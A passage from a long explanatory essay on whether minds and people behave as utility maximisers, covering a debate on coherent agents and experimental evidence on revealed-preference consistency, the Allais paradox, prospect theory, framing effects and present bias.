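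Salamon calls an economy only a "maybe-example" because she doesn't know how it would protect itself from thieves or invading armies. But she points out that nobody has shown how a utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind, either. A further problem, which follows from Soares's argument, is that the farmer and the brewer might turn their economy into something more like a single maximiser if they could make good enough contracts in advance, including insurance.

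Oliver Habryka objected that she was treating expected utility as a particular design for a mind, when it is roughly the condition of not being exploitable. He doesn't know exactly what he values, but he still won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back unless he really likes taxis. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, replied that this begs the question. The argument shows that an agent should be consistent about future states of the world if those are all it cares about. An agent that also cares about how it acts can agree that its behaviour looks exploitable and still want to behave that way. (If such wants count as part of the outcome, it does maximise a utility function, but only in the sense in which anything does.)

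Byrnes's own worry is that an agent that cares only about the distant future will outcompete one that also cares about behaving well, because, other things being equal, it will have more effect on that future. Salamon isn't sure. A mind that wanted only to explore one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising researchers to keep them to its own narrow goal would take a lot of effort. Its successors would then have different goals.

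Richard Ngo also doubts the standard theory, but he expects a single, more elegant theory to replace it rather than several equally good alternatives. Salamon answered with examples from biology, where eyes, sonar and a good sense of smell serve some of the same purposes and all persist. These examples make her suggestion plausible but don't prove it. She says she would want a proof that minds of some other form would tend to keep that form, and she doesn't have one for the economy.

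## How consistent people's purchases and rankings are

Shoppers rarely meet anyone who would exploit their inconsistencies, so their preferences could contain many loops without costing them much money. To check for such loops, economists collect many choices from the same person at different prices and test whether they satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the condition that a set of purchases must meet to fit some utility function.

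### Dividing a budget

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a representative panel of the Netherlands' Dutch-speaking population. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, where a point in one account might cost as much as two points in the other. The computer then picked an account at random, and the person kept only the points in that one. Each person was paid for one of the 25 choices, at €0.25 a point. Putting everything into the cheaper account gives the highest average payoff, and putting the same number of points in both removes the risk. GARP allows either approach, or anything in between, as long as the person's choices are consistent with one another.

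The CCEI runs from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.881, which means budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people with high incomes.

A person who always puts everything into the left-hand account gets a perfect score, even though that account is often more expensive and no more likely to pay out. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They added a copy of each choice with the two accounts swapped, reasoning that nobody has a good reason to care which account is which. The average score fell to 0.733.

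People who chose more consistently in the experiment tended to live in wealthier households. The researchers compared 517 households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures, and found that a household had about 18% more wealth if the person in charge of its finances had a CCEI one standard deviation higher. Taking account of income in earlier years hardly changed this. But people reported their own wealth, and the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.054) when the researchers measured it in euros instead of percentages. Choi and colleagues think the score captures general decision-making ability, which helps people build up wealth. If so, people who score well in the experiment should also be consistent elsewhere, such as when they buy food.

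### How hard the test is to pass

A score of 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing what someone would score by choosing at random. The earlier shopper had 10 to spend on each of two trips. Biscuits cost 1 and apples cost 2 on the first trip, and the prices were swapped on the second. If she chose at random what share of her money to spend on biscuits each time, she would contradict herself only by spending less than a third on biscuits on the first trip and less than a third on apples on the second. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so a shopper with no preferences would appear consistent 89% of the time.

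If a shopper could buy anything on her second trip that she could have bought on her first, and still have money left over, her purchases can't fail a consistency test, even if relative prices have changed. Real incomes often rise by more than relative prices change, so purchases recorded over time can look consistent just because the budget lines rarely cross.

More budgets make the test harder to pass by chance. Someone choosing at random on ten separate pairs of trips like the original one would pass all ten about 31% of the time. Twenty-five budgets form 300 pairs, but we can't multiply the chances in the same way because the pairs share budgets.

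In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry used this kind of benchmark in 2001 to test children. They gave each child 11 lists of three to seven bundles, such as a few bags of crisps with several boxes of juice. The child circled a favourite on each list, had a chance to change the answers, and took home the bundle they had chosen from one of the lists. The table shows how many of the 11 choices conflicted with others. For the random choosers, the researchers drew from the bundles that participants had picked, so popular bundles came up more often.

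| Group | Average number of conflicting choices | Share of the group with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 children aged about 7 | 4.3 | 26% |
| 42 children aged about 11 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 55 undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | 8.3 | 2% |

Even the youngest children did much better than chance, and 11-year-olds did about as well as economics students. The researchers had first tried to use economics lecturers and graduate students as the adult comparison, but they recognised the test and cared more about avoiding embarrassing contradictions than about which snacks they got. Most of them chose bundles that were all crisps or all juice because they knew this would guarantee a pass.

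The pass rate depends on the test, which is why Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of seven-year-olds can choose rationally. In Reinhard Sippel's experiment, which used ten budgets and many goods, 24 of 42 students (57%) failed. When James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and someone else under eight budgets, 9% failed.

### Supermarket records

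Supermarket shoppers spend their own money on things they know well. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) used two years of checkout records from 494 households in an American city, covering 14 kinds of food, including bacon, butter, cereal and coffee. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once.

The researchers then calculated how much an imaginary trader could have made from each household's inconsistent purchases. The typical amount was about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on a monthly food bill of $213. For the shopper with the biscuits and apples, it was 20%.

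Echenique and colleagues also tested whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the contradictions. Shops record shelf prices, but customers with coupons or discounts may pay less. The researchers could not rule out that every household was perfectly consistent and that wrong prices caused all the apparent contradictions. However, they designed the test to reject consistency only on strong evidence, and they acknowledge that it will often miss real contradictions, so the result gives only limited support for utility maximisation.

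Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, reached a less favourable conclusion from different records, which covered all the packaged food and drink that 977 Denver households bought over two years. They made each household's choices consistent by ignoring some comparisons between baskets, counted each ignored comparison as the difference between the two baskets' prices, and looked for the smallest total. For the biscuits and apples, it is enough to ignore one comparison, between a basket that cost 10 and one that cost 8. The difference is 2 out of 20, or 10% of spending. For the Denver households, the total averaged only 0.16% of spending and never exceeded 2.68%. But it would have been only 0.45% for households choosing at random from the same budgets, so most of the apparent consistency came from budgets that gave people little opportunity to contradict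 themselves.

### The same people in both places

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two settings. They used 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, and invited the same customers to divide tokens between two accounts in 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
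| --- | --- | --- |
| Average CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Customers with no contradictions | 28% | 16% |
| Customers who clearly beat a shuffled version of their own choices | 77% | 23% |

The average scores in the experiment and the supermarket are nearly the same, but customers who were consistent in the experiment were no more likely than others to be consistent in the supermarket. This counts against the idea that the score measures a general ability to make decisions. The Dutch result on wealth could still hold, since people may use different skills to manage money and to buy food.

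For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled that person's spending shares, so that January's shares might be paired with June's prices. They counted someone as an approximate maximiser if at most 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real data. This is a harder standard than beating random choice, because the shuffled data still reflect the person's usual tastes and lose only the link between those tastes and prices.

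Someone can fail this test and still have clear preferences. Suppose a shopper spends about half her money on meat every month. Her score will be close to 1, but so will the score of every shuffled version, because her spending varies so little that shuffling it changes almost nothing. The 23% figure is therefore better evidence that monthly purchases respond erratically to prices than that three quarters of shoppers lack clear preferences.

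Part of the difference also comes from what people were choosing. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided a fixed sum between ham and tomatoes, and 44% passed the shuffling test, compared with 86% when the same people divided tokens between two accounts.

### Changing tastes, full cupboards and shared kitchens

Testing for GARP means assuming that tastes stay the same throughout, which is much safer for 25 choices made in one sitting than for two years of shopping. Chen and colleagues checked for changes by splitting each customer's purchases in two, for example into spring and autumn. If tastes differ between the seasons, combining the two halves should create more contradictions than combining two random halves. They found differences in taste between spring and both autumn and winter, between mealtimes and other times of day, and between discounted and full-price purchases.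 But even the largest lowered the CCEI by only half a percentage point more than a random split did, while the average shopper was more than five points short of a perfect score. Echenique and colleagues found no sign that seasons mattered in the American data, perhaps because bacon and coffee are less seasonal than fresh vegetables.

Tastes might change in ways that don't follow the calendar, but it is hard to test whether such a change explains a contradiction. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that we can't observe a change in preferences, whereas we can measure the waste using only prices and purchases.

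Stockpiling is a more specific explanation. The shopper who bought few biscuits when they were cheap and more when they were expensive may have had a full cupboard on the first trip and an empty one on the second. What she eats may satisfy GARP even though her purchases violate it. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by adding up purchases over a month. Fresh vegetables also don't keep for long, although people can freeze meat. The customers in that study were still erratic, so stockpiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

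Dean and Martin found that households with more than one head bought more consistently than those with a single head, and Echenique and colleagues likewise found more severe contradictions in smaller households. Either couples settle on stable compromises, or one person's odd purchases matter less in a bigger shop. Sharing a household might still cause some contradictions, for example if one partner loves biscuits, the other loves apples, and they take turns shopping. When Dean and Martin pooled the purchases of 30 households and treated them as one shopper, they had to ignore comparisons worth about 12% of spending to remove the contradictions, which is more than for 30 households choosing at random (8%).

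None of these explanations applies to the experiments, where people had no stored goods to draw on and no partner to consult. Learning may explain a little of the inconsistency, since the scores of Chen and colleagues' participants rose from 0.967 in the first half of the experiment to 0.981 in the second.

### Real loops or slips?

A contradiction between two baskets could be a misplaced click, but a loop of three, like Maurice's, would be harder to dismiss. Experiments with two goods can't find such loops on their own, because any longer loop then includes a contradiction between two baskets. *Ever since Ellsberg* therefore analyses the choices of 154 people who divided 50 budgets between three accounts. Only 20 of them were perfectly consistent, though the median person fell short of perfect consistency by just 4%. Twenty-five people had longer loops that didn't contain a contradiction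 between two baskets, but all 25 also had simple contradictions elsewhere. Shrinking the budgets enough to remove the simple contradictions also removed the longer loops for all but four people.

An earlier experiment used the same design but told people the odds for all three accounts. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) found that, for most people in that experiment, departures from independence were small compared with failures to rank options consistently or avoid plainly worse ones.

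The best-known evidence for real loops comes from Amos Tversky, who in 1969 offered people choices between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He predicted that people would ignore such small differences and take the bigger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. But the difference in chances between A and E is obvious, and there he expected them to choose E. He picked eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a first session and asked them to choose between each pair 20 times. Most tended to choose in a loop. None of them had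 realised this when they were interviewed afterwards, and some asked to see the records.

People don't always make the same choice from the same pair, so Tversky looked at how often they chose each option. He counted a loop when someone chose A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E and E over A, each more than half the time. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found that chance could explain the results for all but one of the eight students.

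In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised the deeper objection that the choices a person makes most often between pairs of options can form a loop even if her preferences never do. Suppose she spends a third of her time in each of three moods, and in each mood gives her favourite option a utility of 3, the next 2 and the last 1. The table shows how much better one option is than another in each mood.

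| Ranking in this mood | A minus B | B minus C | C minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| B, C, A | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| C, A, B | +1 | −2 | +1 |

A person whose ranking changes over time can choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time and C over A two thirds of the time, even though her ranking is consistent at every moment.

Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a test that allows for changing moods. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a loop, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. In this example they add up to exactly 200%. If she followed the loop 80% of the time on each pair, the percentages would add up to 240%, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new version of Tversky's experiment on 18 people and re-examined data from his study and more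 than 20 others. They found that mixtures of rankings could explain most of the results.

With three options this test is easy to pass, since two thirds of possible combinations of frequencies satisfy it. With five options, as in Tversky's experiment, only about 5% do, so passing is much stronger evidence of consistency. But the test can miss real loops. Someone who followed a loop on half the days and the reverse loop on the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum criticised the approach for this reason. He instead asked people every question twice in the same session and checked whether they repeated their whole pattern of answers. He too found that few people had real loops.

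### Using the time people take

In 2021, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer found another way to separate preferences from noise. It uses the fact that people choose faster when one option seems much better than the other. The woman with three moods chooses B over A only a third of the time, but when she does, the difference between them is 2 instead of 1, so her rarer choices should be her quicker ones. If she had a loop in her preferences and sometimes chose by mistake, her rarer choices would usually come when the two options seemed nearly equal, so they should be slow.

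This works because differences in utility around a loop always add up to zero, as they do in every row of the table, so they can't all favour the more popular option on average. If the times show that someone really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then no fixed utility function plus random noise can explain her choices, however lopsided the noise is.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Michele Garagnani later applied the method to loops, using two existing datasets. They concluded that real loops in people's preferences accounted for a sizeable share of the apparent violations of transitivity. This is the strongest evidence that some loops are not noise. It is compatible with Regenwetter's finding that most people's choices fit a mixture of rankings, because there are few violations overall. The conclusion assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, which could be wrong if,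 for example, they answer quickly out of boredom.

### Showing people their contradictions

If inconsistencies are mistakes, people should want to correct them. To test this, in 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The rules included transitivity, independence and never taking a gamble that is plainly worse. Participants had a reason to answer carefully, because a rule they selected could determine some of their choices for them. The list also included opposite rules, to identify people who would agree to anything.

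Most participants wanted to follow the standard rules, not the opposite ones. Participants then chose between gambles, and the researchers pointed out any choices that broke a rule that person had selected. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many changed their choices, and fewer gave up the rule.

At least some of these people's contradictions were mistakes by their own standards. But the result doesn't show that they had a consistent ranking all along. Maurice could also remove the loop in his preferences among the three holidays once someone pointed it out, by reversing whichever answer was easiest to give up. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking people the same questions many times beforehand. If people were correcting slips, they should change the answers that were unusual for them and end up with the ranking they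 already followed most of the time.

### What would decide the question

In the budget experiments, between 13% and 28% of adults were perfectly consistent when they faced 22 or more budgets, and typical scores were 4% to 12% short of perfect. That is too much inconsistency for an exact utility function, but far less than random choice would produce. A maximiser who makes random mistakes could easily produce scores like these, and so could someone who applies a simple rule imperfectly.

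Repeating the same budgets would help separate noise from stable inconsistency. Suppose the shopper with the biscuits and apples faces both of her budgets 20 times. If her choices vary widely but average out to baskets that satisfy GARP, noise is a good explanation. If she buys nearly the same two baskets every time, noise can't explain the conflict between them. A noisy maximiser should also contradict herself mainly between baskets she values almost equally, and less often when more money is at stake.

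The decisive evidence on rankings would be a person repeating the same loop of preferences in the same direction on different days, well above the 200% limit, and choosing slowly whenever she departed from it. If most people showed such loops between familiar things, the noisy-maximiser model would be wrong even as a description of their choices. If only a few people did, and only for gambles as similar as Tversky's, a utility function with noise would remain a good approximation for everyone else.

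## How people choose under risk and over time

A person can rank biscuits, apples and sums of money consistently without maximising expected utility, which also requires their choices between gambles to satisfy the independence axiom. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two pairs of choices that test this axiom.

### The Allais choices

Imagine that someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, for a separate draw, between C and D.

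| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain million in A. They then take D over C, because a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large. If nothing has a utility of 0, no utility function fits both choices:

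- A over B requires u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m), which means 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).
- D over C requires 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m).

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take from a pair, so they shouldn't affect your choice. If you cover the last column of the table, the two pairs are identical. Savage himself made the Allais choices when he first saw them. After rewriting the options as tickets, he decided that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought the mistake was in the axiom. (A defender of expected utility can also count the frustration of missing a near-certain million as part of the outcome, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests.)

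### How often people make them

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) examines 81 versions of the Allais experiment. The pattern clearly outnumbered the opposite violation (B and C) in 47% of them. The opposite violation dominated in 20%, and neither did in 33%.

The size of the prizes matters a great deal. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, an earlier survey by the same team (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko), includes results from Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, who gave the choices to a representative sample of the Dutch public and to students. The top prize was worth about either $5.7 million or $28. The table shows the share of people whose two choices fit expected utility.

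| Prizes | Dutch public | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary millions | 51% | 64% |
| Imaginary small sums | 79% | 95% |
| Real small sums | 74% | 92% |

The way gambles are presented also affects what people choose. When John Conlisk described the gambles in the usual way, with imaginary prizes in the millions, 44% of people made the Allais choices. When he broke the same gambles into stages, only 11% did.

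Changing the odds can even reverse the pattern. Of the 11 tickets that win the million in A but not in B, ten win the larger prize in B and one wins nothing. In experiments that split such tickets evenly between the best and worst outcomes, the opposite violation is often more common, and 56% of people made it in one experiment.

An expected utility maximiser may take fewer risks when more money is at stake, but should not make the Allais choices at any stakes. People who make them with hypothetical millions therefore violate the independence axiom, even if most of them satisfy it with $28. We know much less about how people choose when the millions are real, because the experiment would be too expensive to run.

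### Can noise explain the violations?

Allais had a second example, now called the common-ratio effect. In the version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair divides the chances of winning in the first by four, which divides both expected utilities by four and so can't change which is higher. Yet 80% of people took the certain $3,000 in the first choice, and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

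The common-ratio pattern appears more often than the Allais pattern, and it clearly outnumbered its opposite in 59% of the 143 experimental designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues examined. But McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) that people who maximise expected utility and make random mistakes could produce this pattern.

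Suppose the certain $3,000 gives Ruth 2 more units of expected utility than the gamble, and she chooses by the logit formula with λ at 1. She takes the certain money 88% of the time. Dividing the chances of winning by four shrinks the difference to 0.5, so she makes more mistakes and takes the 25% chance of $3,000 only 62% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she makes the common-ratio pair of choices, taking the certain $3,000 but rejecting the 25% chance of it, 33% of the time. She makes the opposite pair 7% of the time. An experimenter would see a strong common-ratio effect even though Ruth's preferences satisfy every axiom.

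To get round this problem, the researchers asked 900 people for valuations. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, this would mean asking what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser would name the same sum both times, and the researchers found no systematic tendency to depart from this.

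Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can also distort valuations. They prefer a stricter test on choices, which counts the effect only when the majority choice changes between the two pairs. They use this test because Ruth's mistakes never make her take the 20% chance of $4,000 more than half the time. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its opposite. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own experiments, which used a wider range of gambles, each figure is 10%.

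A group can pass even this stricter test without anyone in it breaking the axiom. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the $3,000 in both pairs, but find the options in the second pair so close that they choose at random. The other third always choose the $4,000. Then 67% take the certain $3,000 and only 33% take the 25% chance of it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if we allow this much noise, choices can hardly ever count against expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who didn't maximise expected utility, and the lenient standard detected this in three of them, while the stricter test detected it in 9,727.

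Asking people the same questions repeatedly helps more than debating what kind of noise to assume in their choices. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each choice 11 times and used response times to separate preferences from mistakes. Where the method could identify a preference, 85% of students preferred the certain option in the common-ratio pairs, but 63% preferred the riskier option once the chances were scaled down. The study also found the Allais pattern in two of the three sets of gambles that tested for it. Noise therefore probably inflates the older figures but doesn't fully explain them.

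Allais's effects depend more on the odds than textbooks suggest. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of odds. Both effects appeared when the odds were close to those in the classic examples. Over much of the remaining range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais pattern was clearly reversed. People also tended to find a mixture of two options, such as a lottery between a certain $27 and a 90% chance of $35, more attractive than expected utility allows. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility predicts this combination of results.

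### Prospect theory

The best known of those alternatives is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. It changes expected utility theory in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of their total wealth. They also weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability. With the figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a gain or loss of x dollars has the value

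v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain, and v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for a loss.

A probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The value of a simple gamble is the value of each outcome multiplied by its weight, added up.

For gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5% and a 99% chance gets about 91%. Falling from certainty to 99% therefore reduces the weight by about nine percentage points, while falling from 11% to 10% reduces it by about one. The theory therefore predicts the Allais choices, in which people are reluctant to give up certainty but care little about the same one-point drop at lower probabilities.

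Here are Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio gambles under both theories, with x^0.88 as the utility of money in each case.

| Option | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 1,183 | 898 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 287 | 334 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 296 | 386 |

Someone who maximises expected utility with this curve chooses the $4,000 option both times. With a steeper or flatter curve, they could choose the $3,000 option both times, but no curve gives the mixed pattern that prospect theory produces.

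Losses count for more than equal gains, which matters when a gamble could leave people worse off. In a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, the win contributes about 26 under prospect theory and the loss about −59, so the theory predicts that people will refuse. An expected utility maximiser with $10,000 whose utility is the square root of wealth would accept, since the bet raises average utility from 100 to about 100.02.

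An expected utility maximiser could refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 if her utility curve bent sharply enough, but Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that this has absurd consequences. If she would refuse that gamble however rich she was, and her utility curve never gets steeper as she gets richer, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. Many people refuse small gambles like the first but would accept the one with a billion-dollar prize. The curvature of a utility function over wealth is therefore a poor explanation of why they avoid small risks.

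With more than two outcomes, the 1979 version of prospect theory can predict that people will prefer a plainly worse gamble. The 1992 version avoids this by making each outcome's weight depend on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) tested this rank dependence directly and found no sign of it.

The original findings have held up well, though. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions, although the effects were often smaller than in 1979. The prizes were again imaginary, so the results show that people's answers are stable across countries and decades, but they don't show that people would choose the same way with their savings.

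Someone who followed prospect theory exactly would give every gamble a number and pick the gamble with the highest one. They would therefore have a utility function over gambles, and money pumps that rely on loops in a person's preferences would not work on them. But they would not average the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is the step that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was supposed to justify.

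### The same outcome in different words

Reference points create a deeper problem, because a change of wording can move them. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read this version:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

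Another group read descriptions of the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

In the first group, which saw the outcomes described as gains, 72% chose the certain option. In the second, which saw them described as losses, only 22% did. Prospect theory predicts this shift because its value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble but will gamble to avoid a certain loss. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original.

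Expected utility is easier to defend here by arguing that the wording was ambiguous than by splitting outcomes, because the same people live and die under both descriptions. David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. If he is right, some of the students chose sensibly, given that they took the options in the two versions to be different.

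### Risk or difficult sums?

The distorted probabilities in prospect theory might reflect how people feel about risk, or they might arise because people can't work out what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by removing the risk.

In one experiment, people valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of those lotteries. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but its description is as complicated as the lottery's. With its 1992 parameter estimates, prospect theory predicts that people will value the lottery at about $3.70. The mirror has no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot explain why someone would value it at more than $2.50.

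On average, people valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors corresponding to small chances and undervalued those corresponding to large chances. They also showed something like an aversion to losses when they couldn't lose anything. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also valued the lotteries further from their average payoffs.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu think that the participants were confused. Three quarters of them got at least one training question wrong. In a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Simonsohn describes the team's reanalysis of the remaining quarter. The typical person in that group valued the mirrors correctly but valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. This suggests that people who understand the task do treat risk differently from arithmetic.

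In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea points out that this depends on using the median, the value in the middle of the group. On average, people in the same quarter still misvalued the mirrors in the usual direction. Both findings can be true if most careful people valued the mirrors correctly and a minority misvalued them badly. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea adds that he never rejected prospect theory as a description of what people do, but is asking what it describes.

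The answer affects whether we should call these patterns preferences. If the patterns come from difficult sums, a calculator should move people's choices towards those of an expected utility maximiser. People should welcome the correction, and anyone acting on their behalf should ignore the distorted weights. If Banki and colleagues are right, many people would still pay extra for the long shot after seeing the correct average payoff, and overruling them would be harder to justify. Oprea's critics have the better case about participants who understood the task, but most didn't, and people often buy insurance or investments they don't fully understand either.

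On either reading, a person may not have one stable attitude to risk. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Each person's answers to questions about how they behave in daily life were fairly consistent with one another and fairly stable over six months. Their choices in gambling tasks were much less stable, and people who took risks in one task often avoided them in another. We would expect this if people improvise a method for each task, as they seem to do when they choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

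### Prediction contests

Examples like Allais's can show that expected utility theory fails in some cases, but not how much it fails overall. To measure that, researchers compare how well different theories predict choices that were not used to build them.

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan compared theories in 2022 by how well they predicted the prices that people put on simple lotteries. On their scale, a theory scored 0% if it did no better than predicting that everyone names the average payoff, and 100% if it predicted as well as any theory could, given how much people vary. Prospect theory scored about 95%. Expected utility is at a disadvantage on this task because people paid more than the average payoff for small chances of winning and less for large ones. With a single prize, a utility curve that explains the high prices for small chances can't also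 explain the low prices for large ones.

Choices between more varied gambles leave more room for improvement. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, many times more than any earlier study. They used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory. For expected utility, a network could draw any utility curve it liked, and for prospect theory it could also draw any curve for the weights. The ranking from worst to best was:

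1. Expected utility, with the best utility curve.
2. Prospect theory, with the best curves for values and weights.
3. A network that could value each gamble in any way, but only by looking at that gamble.
4. A network that could look at both gambles together.

The last step is the most damaging to utility theory. The value of a gamble seems to depend on what else is on offer. If it does, giving each gamble a fixed number cannot represent the choices exactly, whatever the shape of the curves. Peterson and colleagues found that a simpler model could match most of the best network's success by switching between two value curves and two weighting curves depending on the pair of gambles.

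Average payoffs still explain much of how people choose. Ido Erev and colleagues ran an open contest between models and published the results in 2017. In the most successful models, the chooser starts from the average payoff of each option and adjusts it by imagining a few possible results, with some pessimism and some wish to avoid immediate regret. These models reproduced 14 known anomalies, including Allais's, without distorting probabilities. Expected utility with a gently curved utility function also stays close to average payoffs, so it often predicts choices correctly when one gamble is much better than the other. It predicts worst when the options are close in value, which is also when a chooser's mistakes matter least.

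In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a model that predicts human choices, in *Nature*. They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised models did in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison. For gambles, the specialised models included versions of prospect theory.

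Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of the mind. Centaur could repeat 256 digits from memory, for instance, whereas people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still picked the answers that people had given to the original task, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the training data rather than understanding the question.

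These criticisms matter for explaining how people choose, but less for measuring how much of human choice is predictable. Centaur is useful for the second purpose because its predictions show that choices contain regularities that expected utility and prospect theory both miss. A utility theorist who agreed with Friedman that we should judge theories by their predictions would have to concede that Centaur does better than both theories.

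### Biscuits tomorrow

People are also inconsistent over time. Suppose eating some biscuits gives Ruth 6 units of enjoyment at the time but takes away 8 units of health later, so she plans to skip them tomorrow.

The standard economic model multiplies future utility by a fixed factor for each day of delay. It therefore gives a bad effect that comes a day after the enjoyment the same weight relative to that enjoyment, whether both are near or far away. Under this model, even if Ruth is very impatient, if she prefers today to skip tomorrow's biscuits, she will still prefer to skip them when tomorrow comes.

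David Laibson popularised a model of present bias in 1997 that adds one more number, β, and multiplies *everything* that isn't happening now by it:

total = u(now) + β × [δu(tomorrow) + δ²u(the day after) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary daily discount factor. We can set it to 1, since it has little effect over a few days. If β is 0.7, Ruth abandons her plan at teatime.

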